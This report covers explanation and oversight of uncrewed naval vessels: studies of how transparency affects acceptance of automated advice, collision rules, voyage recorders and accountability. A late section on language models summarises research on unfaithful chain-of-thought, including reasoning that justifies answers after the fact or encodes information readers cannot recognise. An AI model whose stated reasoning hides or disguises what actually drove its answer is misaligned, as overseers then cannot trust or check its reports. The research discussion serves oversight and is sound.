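Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly used one task to test fuller explanations. A student chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. The vehicles may travel by air, land or water, and each has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Lower scores are better, and percentages on the screen show how much each one matters. If these are 80%, 10% and 10%, the student only has to compare the vehicles on the most important score, but 45%, 45% and 10% require combining scores. Conditions along the route change some scores. For example, a storm might add 14 minutes to one vehicle's journey.

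Software called the Recommender presents the vehicle it recommends as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The basic display shows how much weight the Recommender gave each score, which roughly corresponds to Level 1. The fuller display covers all three levels. It also marks which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, and its bar graphs show every condition in the calculation and how much each one added or subtracted.

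When the Recommender chose the wrong vehicle, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students with the fuller display could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, because the storm's symbol would be missing or the graph would show, say, 10 minutes instead of 14. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, so students couldn't reject every recommendation with a mistake.

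Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Each completed 100 missions with each display and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. These are the results for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels:

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | 85% | 91% |
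| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Correct decisions, calculated from the two rates | About 82% | About 87% |

(A summary table in the article appears to swap the hit rates for the two displays. The figures here come from its detailed results, which agree with its statistical tests.)

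Fuller reasons for the system's recommendations made students faster and more accurate, and the students reported slightly less workload and more trust. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from accepting more of the correct recommendations. Students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

The same 64 students had chosen correctly 84% of the time in practice missions without advice, taking 14 seconds on average. Compared with that, the basic display made them faster but not more accurate, and only the fuller display improved their accuracy. There were just 20 practice missions, too few to be sure of such small differences.

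Tatasciore and colleagues interpret the change in c as a stronger bias towards agreeing with the Recommender, but the numbers also fit a less worrying explanation. If right advice starts to look sounder while wrong advice looks the same as before, the midpoint from which c is measured moves. c then falls by half the increase in d', so a student who keeps exactly the same standard appears more biased. Here d' rose by 0.39, so c should have fallen by about 0.20, and it fell by 0.17. The fuller display made right advice more convincing without making wrong advice less convincing, and the students may not have lowered their standard.

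### Reliable aids and mixed results

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 people on the same kind of task with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, and a hit counted only if they got both answers right. This made it harder to score well by blindly agreeing with the aid.

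People using the less detailed of two displays scored fewer hits with the 65% reliable aid than with the 90% reliable one. The other display, which gave fuller reasons, removed that difference and so reduced disuse of the less reliable aid. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

Fuller reasons made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid. Participants rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with fuller reasons and 67% with less detail. With fuller reasons, participants using the 65% reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations. These rates are rough because each participant had at most 12 wrong recommendations to judge. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the reasons when the aid was nearly always right, but without eye-tracking they couldn't tell whether people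 had failed to look or had looked and misunderstood.

In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) on managing several uncrewed vehicles, greater transparency increased automation bias, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. Participants rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice.

People might study the reasons for a recommendation more carefully if they had asked to see them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an 80% reliable Recommender. In some missions the researchers chose which of two displays the students saw, and in others the students could ask for the fuller one. They asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, though 12 students in the first and 21 in the second never did. Students in the first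 experiment asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Students were no more accurate when they could choose than they were with either fixed display.

The fixed displays also produced a weaker result than in 2024. In the first experiment, fuller reasons raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, with no significant change in sensitivity. This looks more like persuasion than the 2024 result does, because students agreed more without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In the second experiment, fuller reasons raised the hit rate and sped up decisions, but the overall test for a difference in sensitivity was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

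Practice may affect how much a fuller display helps. In the first third of the second experiment, there was no difference between students with the fuller display and those with the basic one, but by the last third, those with the fuller display were significantly better at separating right from wrong advice. In the first experiment, the display changed unpredictably from one mission to the next, which may have kept students from learning to read the graphs.

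Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. On average, fuller reasons raised hit rates and sensitivity, shortened decisions, reduced workload and increased trust, but did not improve correct rejection. The pooled result is more reliable than any single experiment, but it comes from one group using nearly the same task each time. The four earlier experiments in the pool all found gains in sensitivity, so the group apparently left out the one by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found a loss. A broader meta-analysis cited by Pharmer and colleagues also found that transparency made human-machine teams more accurate.

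### Confidence labels and percentages

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw a label with every recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant 90% confident and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the Recommender really was right that often. They accepted less advice with the weaker label and took longer over it:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
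| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so students with labels did no better overall than students without them. Fuller reasons didn't help people make better use of the labels either.

One reason may be that operators with no other information were better off accepting the advice under either label, since advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be right than wrong. In an experiment on aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, low confidence meant that the aid was right only 25% of the time. Confidence information reduced automation bias among the pilots in that experiment. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was the right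 choice three times out of four but meant that they also rejected the advice that was correct.

The students also made only partial use of the stronger label. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the formula from the section on measuring trust gives a best c of about −0.22 for "somewhat confident" advice and −1.22 for "highly confident" advice. The students averaged −0.23 and −0.53, so they were almost exactly right on the "somewhat confident" advice but too sceptical of the "highly confident" advice. About 88% of their decisions on the latter were correct, compared with the 90% they would have achieved by accepting all of it. A captain might still prefer their scepticism, because a confident mistake about an airliner does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

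Pharmer and colleagues showed confidence percentages to half of the students in their second collision experiment and also found no benefit. The students with percentages accepted 61% of wrong advice and the others accepted 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages also understated how much the aid's accuracy differed between easy and difficult problems. They ranged from 75% to 80% on easy problems, where the aid was always right, and from 65% to 69% on difficult problems, where it was right 58% of the time. A navy should compare an aid's confidence figures with its actual results before displaying them.

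Labels may be more useful on a busy watch. The students choosing vehicles had only one task, but in other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review, graded alarms helped people who were doing a second task at the same time.

Designers can also explain a system before anyone uses it. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. An earlier version had ignored the rules. Students accepted 72% of the new version's advice to turn, compared with 66% for the old one. They accepted 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% for the old one. This is the most encouraging sign in these studies that an explanation might reduce misuse, but the evidence is weak because the aid's calculation had changed along with the instructions, the comparison was between separate studies, and each student in the new one saw only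 four wrong recommendations to turn.

### Tests with ship navigators

In a 2024 experiment with ship navigators, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues examined how a system's transparency and the complexity of the situation affected situation awareness, workload and performance. Tatasciore and colleagues list it among studies of experts in realistic simulations, which have generally supported the idea that transparency improves performance. They also cite it when advising care in adding transparency where decisions are urgent, as in navigation. Their summary doesn't include hit or correct rejection rates, so it doesn't show whether the navigators had the same difficulty as the students in rejecting wrong advice.

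An earlier review by van de Merwe's group, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found mixed effects on workload. In one experiment, people looked at the displays for longer when the displays showed more information. In another, reported workload rose, which the researchers attributed to the extra text participants had to read. Other studies found no change or a reduction. Gegoff and colleagues think their participants became faster partly because the display used symbols and graphs where others had used text.

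Officers have less time to read an explanation when the danger is close. At a closing speed of 24 knots, 20 seconds of reading uses up about 3% of a four-mile gap but more than a quarter of a half-mile one. For close contacts, the display should show the new course and predicted distance on the chart and give the written reasons later.

### Software that learned to avoid collisions

A neural network trained on thousands of encounters has no hand-written rule to display, so engineers have to construct the explanation separately.

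One common method is to change each input slightly and measure how much the recommendation changes. If raising the contact's speed by one knot changes the recommended turn from 30 degrees to 38, while a different rudder setting changes nothing, speed gets a high influence score and rudder setting a low one. Seafarers in the Antwerp survey saw scores of this general kind, though not from a working system.

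Influence scores show which information the software used, which may differ from what it should have used. A high score for another ship's speed looks reasonable whether or not the recommended turn is safe. A low score can be more revealing. If the other ship's course had almost no influence on a recommendation to cross ahead of it, the officer has good reason to refuse.

Another approach uses a neural network only to recognise objects and leaves the choice of manoeuvre to a separate program with explicit rules. Zhang and colleagues describe one system that combines sensor data with a map of maritime regulations and then plans a path. An officer could follow how the rules led to a turn, but if the network labelled a militia vessel as a fishing boat, the officer could not tell why.

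Zhang and colleagues also describe methods whose reported results come from calculations or simulations. One sorts a vessel's sensor readings into recognisable states, such as manual or autonomous operation, and its developers judged it by a mathematical score for how cleanly the groups separated. Another, tested in simulation, estimates the possible loss from a collision and uses colours to compare costs. Such results can show that a method describes the data well, but finding out whether it helps people catch more errors requires a trial with operators. Overall, the review finds that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust.

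### Why a good explanation can hide an error

Suppose a small wooden boat is drifting three miles from the ship in the earlier example, on a bearing of 030, and the radar software has discarded the boat's echo as a wave. The software still recommends turning right to 030, which would take the ship to the boat in 15 minutes. The explanation leaves out the boat, but every line of it is still true. Contact 14 is crossing from the right, this ship must give way, and the turn will open the distance between them to 1.8 miles.

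Reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal a missing contact, because the explanation and the recommendation come from the same incomplete list. It may even make things worse, because an officer who has worked through the rule and the predicted distance and found both in order may feel less need to look out of the window.

Corrupted data can have the same effect. If an enemy feeds the ship a false position, the software will calculate a sensible course from the wrong place and give sensible reasons for it.

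The Recommender's mistakes were easier to catch, since everything a student needed was on the screen. But the student had to notice that something was missing from the graph, which meant checking the map and the messages one condition at a time. The graph showed a finished comparison with the better vehicle outlined in green. Confirming that this comparison supports Plan A takes much less work than checking whether it is complete. This may be why fuller explanations helped students accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

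### Showing the raw data

People can still accept wrong advice when the original evidence appears beside the reasons. In the vehicle task, the map and messages stayed on screen with both displays, yet students in 2024 accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. No group worked without the raw data, so the experiments can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

A different kind of evidence may help more than a second view of the same data. Zhang and colleagues describe a Norwegian bridge simulator test that compared radar alone with radar plus a narrow camera view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer, and said that a full view would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. This evidence is limited, and the test examined how an operator chose a manoeuvre, not whether they caught a machine's mistake.

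To help an officer notice the wooden boat, a designer could draw the recommended course over the unfiltered radar picture. The officer would see a faint echo on the ship's planned path without searching the whole screen. The display could also list the contacts and conditions that the calculation left out. Both ideas make it easier to look for what is missing, but they need to be tested in cases where the system's advice is wrong before a navy relies on them.

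### Making the operator judge first

An officer who decides on a manoeuvre before seeing the software's choice can compare the two. If the officer wants to slow down because of a wooden boat and the software recommends a turn, the disagreement prompts the officer to look again.

The first 2025 experiment came close to testing this. Students saw each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and then rated the mission's difficulty. But the vehicles' scores were hidden during those six seconds, so students couldn't yet work out an answer, and the experiment had no comparison group without the preview. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the preview may have made fuller reasons less helpful, though that is the only hint available. The Antwerp seafarers did write down their own plans first, but they never received wrong advice.

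The remedy is therefore still a reasonable idea that none of these studies has properly tested. It also takes time. The delay does no harm in a training simulator, and an officer avoiding a merchant ship can usually allow for it, but an officer facing a fast missile cannot.

### Alerts when reliance looks wrong

Software can also monitor how the operator uses it and interrupt when that use seems unwise. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable once a thunderstorm began. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability.

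Participants in some groups received an alert if they kept choosing the automatic inspection when their own was likely to be better. The alert was a warning sign, a sound, a cartoon drone or a written message that read, "This choice might not be a good idea." Of the 194 people who started, 116 inspected enough checkpoints for the analysis.

| | No alert | Written alert |
|---|---|---|
| Manual inspections in good weather | 15% | 17% |
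| Manual inspections in the storm | 22% | 63% |
| Sensitivity, d', in the storm | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections in the storm | 60% | 72% |

People without alerts hardly changed their behaviour, even though the storm was obvious and the reliability indicator had dropped. Displaying the system's reliability was therefore not enough to make them act on it. The written alert worked best and was the only one to raise sensitivity significantly above that of the group without alerts. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which had only 18 to 29 people each.

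The alert seems to have worked by getting people to stop using the drone's inspection. Participants' own inspections in the storm were right 86% of the time. Making 63% of inspections by hand at that rate and leaving the other 37% to a drone that is right half the time would give correct results about 73% of the time. The observed figure was 72%, so the switch to manual inspection could account for the result even if nobody became better at recognising the drone's mistakes.

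This kind of alert requires software that can detect when the person is likely to do better than the software. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they controlled the weather and the drone's reliability. A ship's software could estimate its own reliability from wave height or visibility if engineers had tested it in those conditions. It would probably miss a deception that made the data look normal, and an operator who had learned to expect alerts might then trust the software because no alert appeared.

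### Design choices and their evidence

| Choice | Evidence | Sensible use on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Show reasons and expected results in graphs | Six pooled experiments: more right advice accepted and faster decisions, but no more wrong advice rejected | Where crews reject too much good advice |
| Let the operator ask for more detail | Two experiments: no gain in accuracy, and some people never asked | For background detail, never for a warning |
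| Show confidence | No overall gain from labels or percentages | Only after checking the figures against results, and with an instruction for low confidence |
| Explain the criteria beforehand | Better results than in an earlier study, whose aid also worked differently | In every operator's training, with examples of the aid's mistakes |
| Keep raw data in view | Students with raw data still missed errors; one simulator test supports adding a camera | Always, with the recommended course drawn over it |
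| Ask for the operator's judgment first | No direct test | In simulators, and for slow decisions at sea |
| Alert the operator to unwise reliance | One online experiment: a large change in behaviour, no significant gain in accuracy | For measurable conditions such as sea state, with a message that suggests what to do |

Whether to give a crew fuller explanations depends on which mistake it makes. Minehunters who dismiss correct alarms might benefit from seeing which features of a sonar image led the software to flag it, since fuller explanations have most consistently helped people accept correct advice. A supervisor who has watched a USV choose safe courses for weeks is more likely to miss a course that leads towards a wooden boat. A second sensor and a clear view of the raw radar would help that supervisor more than a fuller account of why the software chose the course.

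## Explaining a vessel's behaviour to other ships and to investigators

Displays help the person at the console, but other people also have to understand what a USV does. An officer on a nearby ship needs to know where it will go next. After an accident, an investigator, a commander or a court needs to know why it moved as it did.

### How ships read each other

Mariners judge another ship's intentions mainly from its movements. Under the COLREGs, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, an officer must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. When two ships under engine power cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. The other ship is the stand-on vessel and should keep its course and speed, as *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement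 learning for autonomous ships* (2022) summarises, so each officer acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

Rule 8 makes that prediction easier. Where circumstances allow, a ship must act early and make any change of course or speed large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar". It should avoid a series of small changes, which another officer could mistake for poor steering.

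Other signals have a short range or carry little information. At night a ship shows a green light on its right side and a red one on its left, so a change from green to red reveals a turn. But a vessel of Seahawk's length only needs side lights visible at two nautical miles and a whistle audible at about one. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", and five or more mean that the officer doubts what the other ship is doing. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's name, position, course and speed by radio, according to *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025). But even accurate AIS data gives only the present course, not a turn planned for five minutes later.

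An officer can also radio the other ship. Under IMO's MASS Code, remote operators should be able to communicate through the ship's own equipment, so a local call can reach them, but they may be busy with another vessel. Zhang and colleagues report that remote operators often decide without direct contact with nearby ships, whereas conventional crews quickly coordinate by radio, flares or sirens.

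### Duties that assume a seafarer

The COLREGs date from 1972, and their drafters had human seafarers in mind. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* points out that the 41 rules lack specific, measurable quantities. Several duties are therefore hard to turn into code:

- **Lookout.** Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other suitable means, to make a full appraisal of the situation. Cameras and microphones can replace eyes and ears, but a seafarer also notices things nobody told them to look for, such as a person waving from a raft.
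- **Doubt.** An officer who is unsure whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does, and must not make assumptions from scanty radar information. Software needs a measure of doubt to do the same.
- **Good seamanship.** Compliance with the other rules does not excuse neglect of a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires.
- **Departure from the rules.** Special circumstances may make a departure necessary to avoid immediate danger.

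The last duty, to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid a collision, is probably the hardest to program. Other ships can't predict what software will do if it departs from the rules readily, but software that never departs from them may hold a lawful course into a collision when another ship fails to give way. A remote operator can judge when to depart from the rules, but only with a working link and enough time.

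Fuzzy logic, one approach that Zhang and colleagues describe, replaces yes-or-no conditions with scores from 0 to 1. It combines distance, speed and the ship's ability to manoeuvre into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". The scores make the judgment behind this advice visible, but an engineer still has to use judgment to choose them beforehand. For example, passing half a mile from another ship might score 0.9 for danger in open water and 0.3 near a harbour.

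IMO's MASS Code doesn't supply the numbers either. It requires autonomous navigation to comply with the COLREGs and gives a MASS no privilege over conventional ships. A MASS will also encounter ships whose crews break the rules. An analysis of 513 reported collisions, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor.

### A correct turn that nobody notices

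The crossing in the previous section can show how a defensible manoeuvre misleads another ship. This time the vessel heading north is a USV, and contact 14, heading west 5.9 nautical miles away, is a small cargo ship. As before, both are making 12 knots and will pass 0.3 miles apart in 21 minutes unless the USV gives way. Its software calculates the smallest turn that will keep it a mile clear, and the USV immediately turns 14 degrees to starboard.

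The turn is early, is in the right direction and takes the USV safely behind the cargo ship. The COLREGs set no minimum angle, so a lawyer could defend the turn, although another could argue that it was not "readily apparent". The cargo ship's officer is too far away to see the USV's side lights. On radar, a small vessel's estimated course can wander by several degrees in a swell, and the officer, who is busy with another contact, misses the turn.

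Nine minutes later, the officer still thinks the USV is on its old course and halves the cargo ship's speed to let it cross ahead. If the USV had kept its course, slowing down would have increased the passing distance from 0.3 to 0.8 miles. Because the USV turned, slowing down reduces the distance from 1.0 mile to 0.2.

| USV's turn to starboard | Change in bearing after six minutes | Closest approach if the cargo ship holds its course and speed | Closest approach if it halves its speed after nine minutes |
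|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1° | 0.3 miles | 0.8 miles |
| 14° | 5° | 1.0 mile | 0.2 miles |
| 30° | 9° | 1.8 miles | 1.3 miles |
| 50° | 15° | 2.8 miles | 2.5 miles |

(These figures treat changes of course and speed as instant.)

A large turn is easier to notice and leaves more room if the other officer misses it. Turning late causes a similar problem to turning too little. The USV could wait 12 minutes, turn 35 degrees and still pass about a mile away, but by then the ships would be only 2.5 miles apart. During those 12 minutes, the USV would appear to the cargo ship's officer not to be giving way. If the officer halved the ship's speed just as the USV turned, the two vessels would pass 0.6 miles apart.

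Designers can therefore set a minimum turn and check each planned manoeuvre against likely reactions, such as the other ship slowing down. Common simulations omit these reactions. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, the other ships keep to straight, predictable paths. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) tested its software against recorded AIS tracks of real vessels. A ship that follows a recording moves realistically but can't react to the USV or misread it. According to the study, autonomous and conventional ships each have to predict what the other will do.

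### Proposed signals

There is little direct evidence of how navigators respond to autonomous ships at sea. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evidence from operational deployment is limited and that many proposed displays are still concepts or simulations. One proposal uses colour-changing LED strips on the hull to show states such as "ready" or "warning". Another, ZWIPP, has 24 rotating panels and LED strips that display 13 messages about a vessel's status and intentions. Its designers have tested it only in 3D simulation, without sound.

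Such displays might help people on a quay or a nearby boat. But at one nautical mile, a person with standard eyesight can read only letters at least 2.7 metres high, and the two vessels in the example needed to understand each other at several miles.

At that distance, a ship could send its planned route to other ships' charts over the VHF Data Exchange System, a digital radio service. The cargo ship's officer would then have seen the 14-degree turn as a line passing behind the ship. But small boats may have no receiver, and a ship that changes its plan has to send the new one before anyone acts on the old one. A navy may also refuse to broadcast where its scouts are going. A large, early turn needs no extra equipment on either ship.

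Zhang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that lets ships negotiate. In simulations, it produced unambiguous solutions when the collision rules could be interpreted in more than one way. According to the review, this increased navigators' trust in autonomous vessels, but trust predicts behaviour only weakly, so it is unclear whether the navigators would have manoeuvred differently.

A simpler idea is a light that means "nobody aboard". Other officers would know not to expect a person on the bridge and might leave more room. But some might push in front of the vessel, expecting it to give way, and the light might help an enemy find a vessel to capture. The navigation chapter of IMO's MASS Code adds no such light. The COLREGs already allow governments to give warships extra lights that nobody could mistake for existing ones, so a navy could try the idea. It should not use the lights for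 a vessel "not under command", which mean that exceptional circumstances prevent the vessel from manoeuvring as the rules require.

Better evidence could come from a planned trial period for the Code. The U.S. Coast Guard says IMO expects to use the Maritime Safety Committee's next session to finalise a framework for governments to submit data on the trial. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group was due to take this up in December 2026. If governments collected data only on collisions, they would miss most misunderstandings, because an officer who slows or turns in time has no accident to report.

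### What investigators need on record

After a close pass between the USV and the cargo ship, investigators could reconstruct both tracks from radar. To find out why the USV turned only 14 degrees, they would also need to know what data its software received, how it was configured, and what the operator saw and did.

Most large merchant ships carry a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) lists what the recorder must store. The MASS Code applies the existing recorder requirements to every MASS and adds others, including a log detailed enough to restore a "complete record" of operations. The log covers remote operation and automated decisions where they apply.

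| Record | What it can settle in the example | Voyage data recorder | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Whether the cargo ship was in the data | Radar display, AIS, position, speed and depth; no camera images or raw radar | Part of a "complete record", with no list of sensors |
| Software version | Whether an update changed the turn | Versions of the sensors and charts; no item for decision software | Not named |
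| Settings | Who chose a one-mile limit and no minimum turn | Heading or track controller settings | Not named |
| Recommendation | Whether the software considered a larger turn | No item | Automated decision-making |
| Screen | Whether the operator could see the cargo ship | Copies of the main radar and chart displays | Data that the remote centre used or received |
| Operator's action | Whether anyone approved or overrode the turn | Rudder and engine orders, bridge sound | Remote operations |
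| Link status | Whether an override could have arrived in time | No item | Monitoring required; logging not named |

The older standard allows a recorder to store extra items, and some of the gaps are smaller than they look. If a decision aid draws its recommended course on the main chart display, the recorder will save it, but it would not save a recommendation shown on a separate tablet. On a ship with nobody aboard, the bridge microphones would also not record the important conversation, which takes place at the remote operations centre. The Code requires the centre to keep its data in tamper-proof storage.

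Records made on the vessel and ashore need a common clock. If an operator presses "stop" three seconds before the USV turns, but the clock ashore is five seconds fast, the combined log will show the order two seconds after the turn, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the operator reacted too late. The 2012 standard requires the recorder to use an external time source and to note when it falls back on its internal clock. A navy should expect these notes during jamming, because ships commonly get the time from satellites.

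Four cameras recording at five megabits per second each would produce about 216 gigabytes a day, or 6.5 terabytes in 30 days. A vessel could store that much, but sending it ashore would require a continuous 20-megabit-per-second link. The vessel could instead send the settings, recommendations and operator's actions ashore immediately and keep the images aboard. If it sinks, investigators may have only the recorder's protected capsules, which need to hold just 48 hours of data. The recorder's main storage and the Code's logs must go back at least 30 days, but a dispute can easily start after that. Software could mark a recording for permanent storage whenever two ships pass closer than planned or an operator overrides the system.

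Neither standard binds warships, so navies have to set their own requirements. The Code's section on explainable software closely follows the wording of the "traceable" principle in the AI ethics principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Under both, relevant personnel should understand the technology and have auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These documents explain how engineers built the system, but investigators need the log to explain a particular turn.

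If an enemy captures a naval vessel, its logs may reveal what its sensors can detect and which contacts it ignored. Merchant logs mostly don't carry this risk. Encryption helps, but if the vessel erases its keys to protect this information, the only images of an accident may also become unreadable. Keeping a second copy of the keys ashore would avoid this.

### Causes and later explanations

A log records events inside the system as they happen, while an explanation produced afterwards is a hypothesis about why they happened and may be plausible but wrong.

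An investigator might use software to compare the USV's track with the COLREGs. The software might produce the explanation that the USV turned to starboard to give way because the cargo ship was crossing from the right. This explanation fits the rules and the track. But the investigator may then find in the log that the USV's own software had discarded the cargo ship's echo as a wave, and that the USV avoided the ship by luck because its planned route happened to bend 14 degrees at that point.

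The investigator can test the explanation by running the same software version with the same settings and sensor data, but with the cargo ship removed. If the USV still turns 14 degrees, the cargo ship did not cause the turn. The record therefore needs to include versions and settings as well as tracks. Some software also uses random numbers or depends on the order in which data arrive, so the log must include both or the investigator must run the test many times.

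Even a perfect log may be hard to understand. A neural network's log could contain millions of intermediate values that mean nothing to a court. Somebody still has to summarise them, and investigators can then check the summary against the log. They check people's accounts against recordings in much the same way. An officer may sincerely remember seeing the other ship early, but the bridge recording can show otherwise.

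### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model makes it easier to ask for explanations. Zhang and colleagues describe proposed interfaces that would let operators ask about a ship's state and intentions by voice or text. If the model only summarises a separate navigation program's log, anyone can check its answer against the log. If the model also recommends what the ship should do, its written reasoning may not match how it reached that recommendation.

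Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer it had already reached, write text that supports its calculation without revealing it, or encode information in the text that readers can't recognise.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a test like the one with the missing cargo ship to 16 advanced models. The researchers removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time to see whether the answer depended on it. They also showed the model each sentence alone and shuffled the order. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the researchers called such reasoning "decorative". Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning,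 which rewards successful answers, did better. But visible reasoning did not guarantee a better result, as Grok-4's reasoning mode scored only 1.4% on one task, lower than its ordinary mode.

These results are grounds for caution about a model's stated reasons, but they don't prove that the removed sentences were false. If two facts each justify a turn, deleting one won't change the recommendation even if the model used both. The tasks, judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems, were also very different from navigation.

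*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, so a long explanation is not a good sign. It also reports that most tests of faithfulness have covered companies' proprietary models or a single family of open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. This gap matters at sea because a navy that needs a model to work aboard without a communications link might well choose an open-weight one. The paper also describes research that found training can narrow the difference between a model's stated and actual reasoning.

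As of November 2026, no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured faithfulness differently, so a buyer can't easily compare their models. The paper recommends comparing scores from before and after a model's later stages of training, which can make its reasoning less faithful. A navy that trains a purchased model further on its own data would need to repeat the tests. It should also save the reasons the model gave the operator, because even if they don't reliably explain why the model recommended a turn, they are good evidence of what the operator knew.

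### Whether anyone can fairly answer for the result

Some critics argue that opaque software leaves nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee or control. The programmer could not predict what the weapon would do in a particular battle, the commander did not choose its target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. Others call this missing responsibility a *responsibility gap*.

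Zhang and colleagues are concerned that if operators can't understand or explain a ship's automated decision, it becomes hard to hold them accountable for it, even though they remain formally responsible.

Navies have traditionally replied that command does not depend on understanding every machine aboard. A captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep, and may fire a missile without being able to explain its guidance circuits. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the officer of it. Merchant shipping has similar rules. The COLREGs don't excuse a vessel's owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglect, and the MASS Code makes the master responsible whatever the software is doing.

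This reply shows that someone can always be required to answer, but not that punishing them would be fair. An officer may lose a command after an accident without being guilty of a crime, and an owner may have to pay for damage without having done anything wrong. Criminal guilt usually requires more, such as knowledge of a danger or reckless disregard for it. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is also limited to subordinates' crimes that commanders knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so a court would look mainly at the commander's own decision to use it.

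For that decision, a commander needs to know how often the neural network is wrong, in which conditions, and what the vessel does when the link fails, but not why the network gives each label. It is fair to blame an officer who sends a USV into waves higher than any in its tests, even if nobody can explain the network. If the tests were adequate and a very rare error still kills someone, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same can be true when a hidden crack breaks a rudder, so this part of the gap is not unique to AI.

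Opacity does more harm when it hides who made a decision. In the cargo ship example, the USV's commanding officer may have set the one-mile limit and left out a minimum turn. Or the officer may have ordered a minimum turn of 30 degrees, which a contractor's update then removed. Both would produce the same track, and without the software version and settings, the commanding officer would probably take the blame either way. A navy that buys or hires USVs therefore needs a contract that gives its investigators the logs and a working copy of every software version the vessels have used.

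## Testing the team and training its operators

A navy that keeps a working copy of every software version for investigators can also test those copies for failures before an accident. Software is the cheapest part of the team to test, so it makes sense to start there, then add the vessel, the operator and finally the rest of the force. Each stage costs more per trial and allows fewer trials, but includes something the earlier ones left out.

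| Stage | Example of a trial | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A simulated crossing with a cargo ship | How often one version chooses a bad turn | Spray on the cameras, a sticking rudder |
| Vessel | The same crossing at sea, with a safety crew | Whether the sensors and machinery work with the software | Whether a supervisor would catch a bad turn |
| Operator with the system | The software discards an echo during a normal watch | How often people notice, and how quickly | Conflicting orders, other ships using the same link |
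| Whole force | An exercise in which the supervising ship "sinks" | Who takes control, and whether they have what they need | How often rare failures occur |

A simulator can run 3,000 crossings overnight, while a USV that met one ship an hour would need 125 days at sea to collect as many. But if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way, repeating one simulated crossing 3,000 times provides no more information than running it once, so engineers have to vary the traffic, weather and sensor errors.

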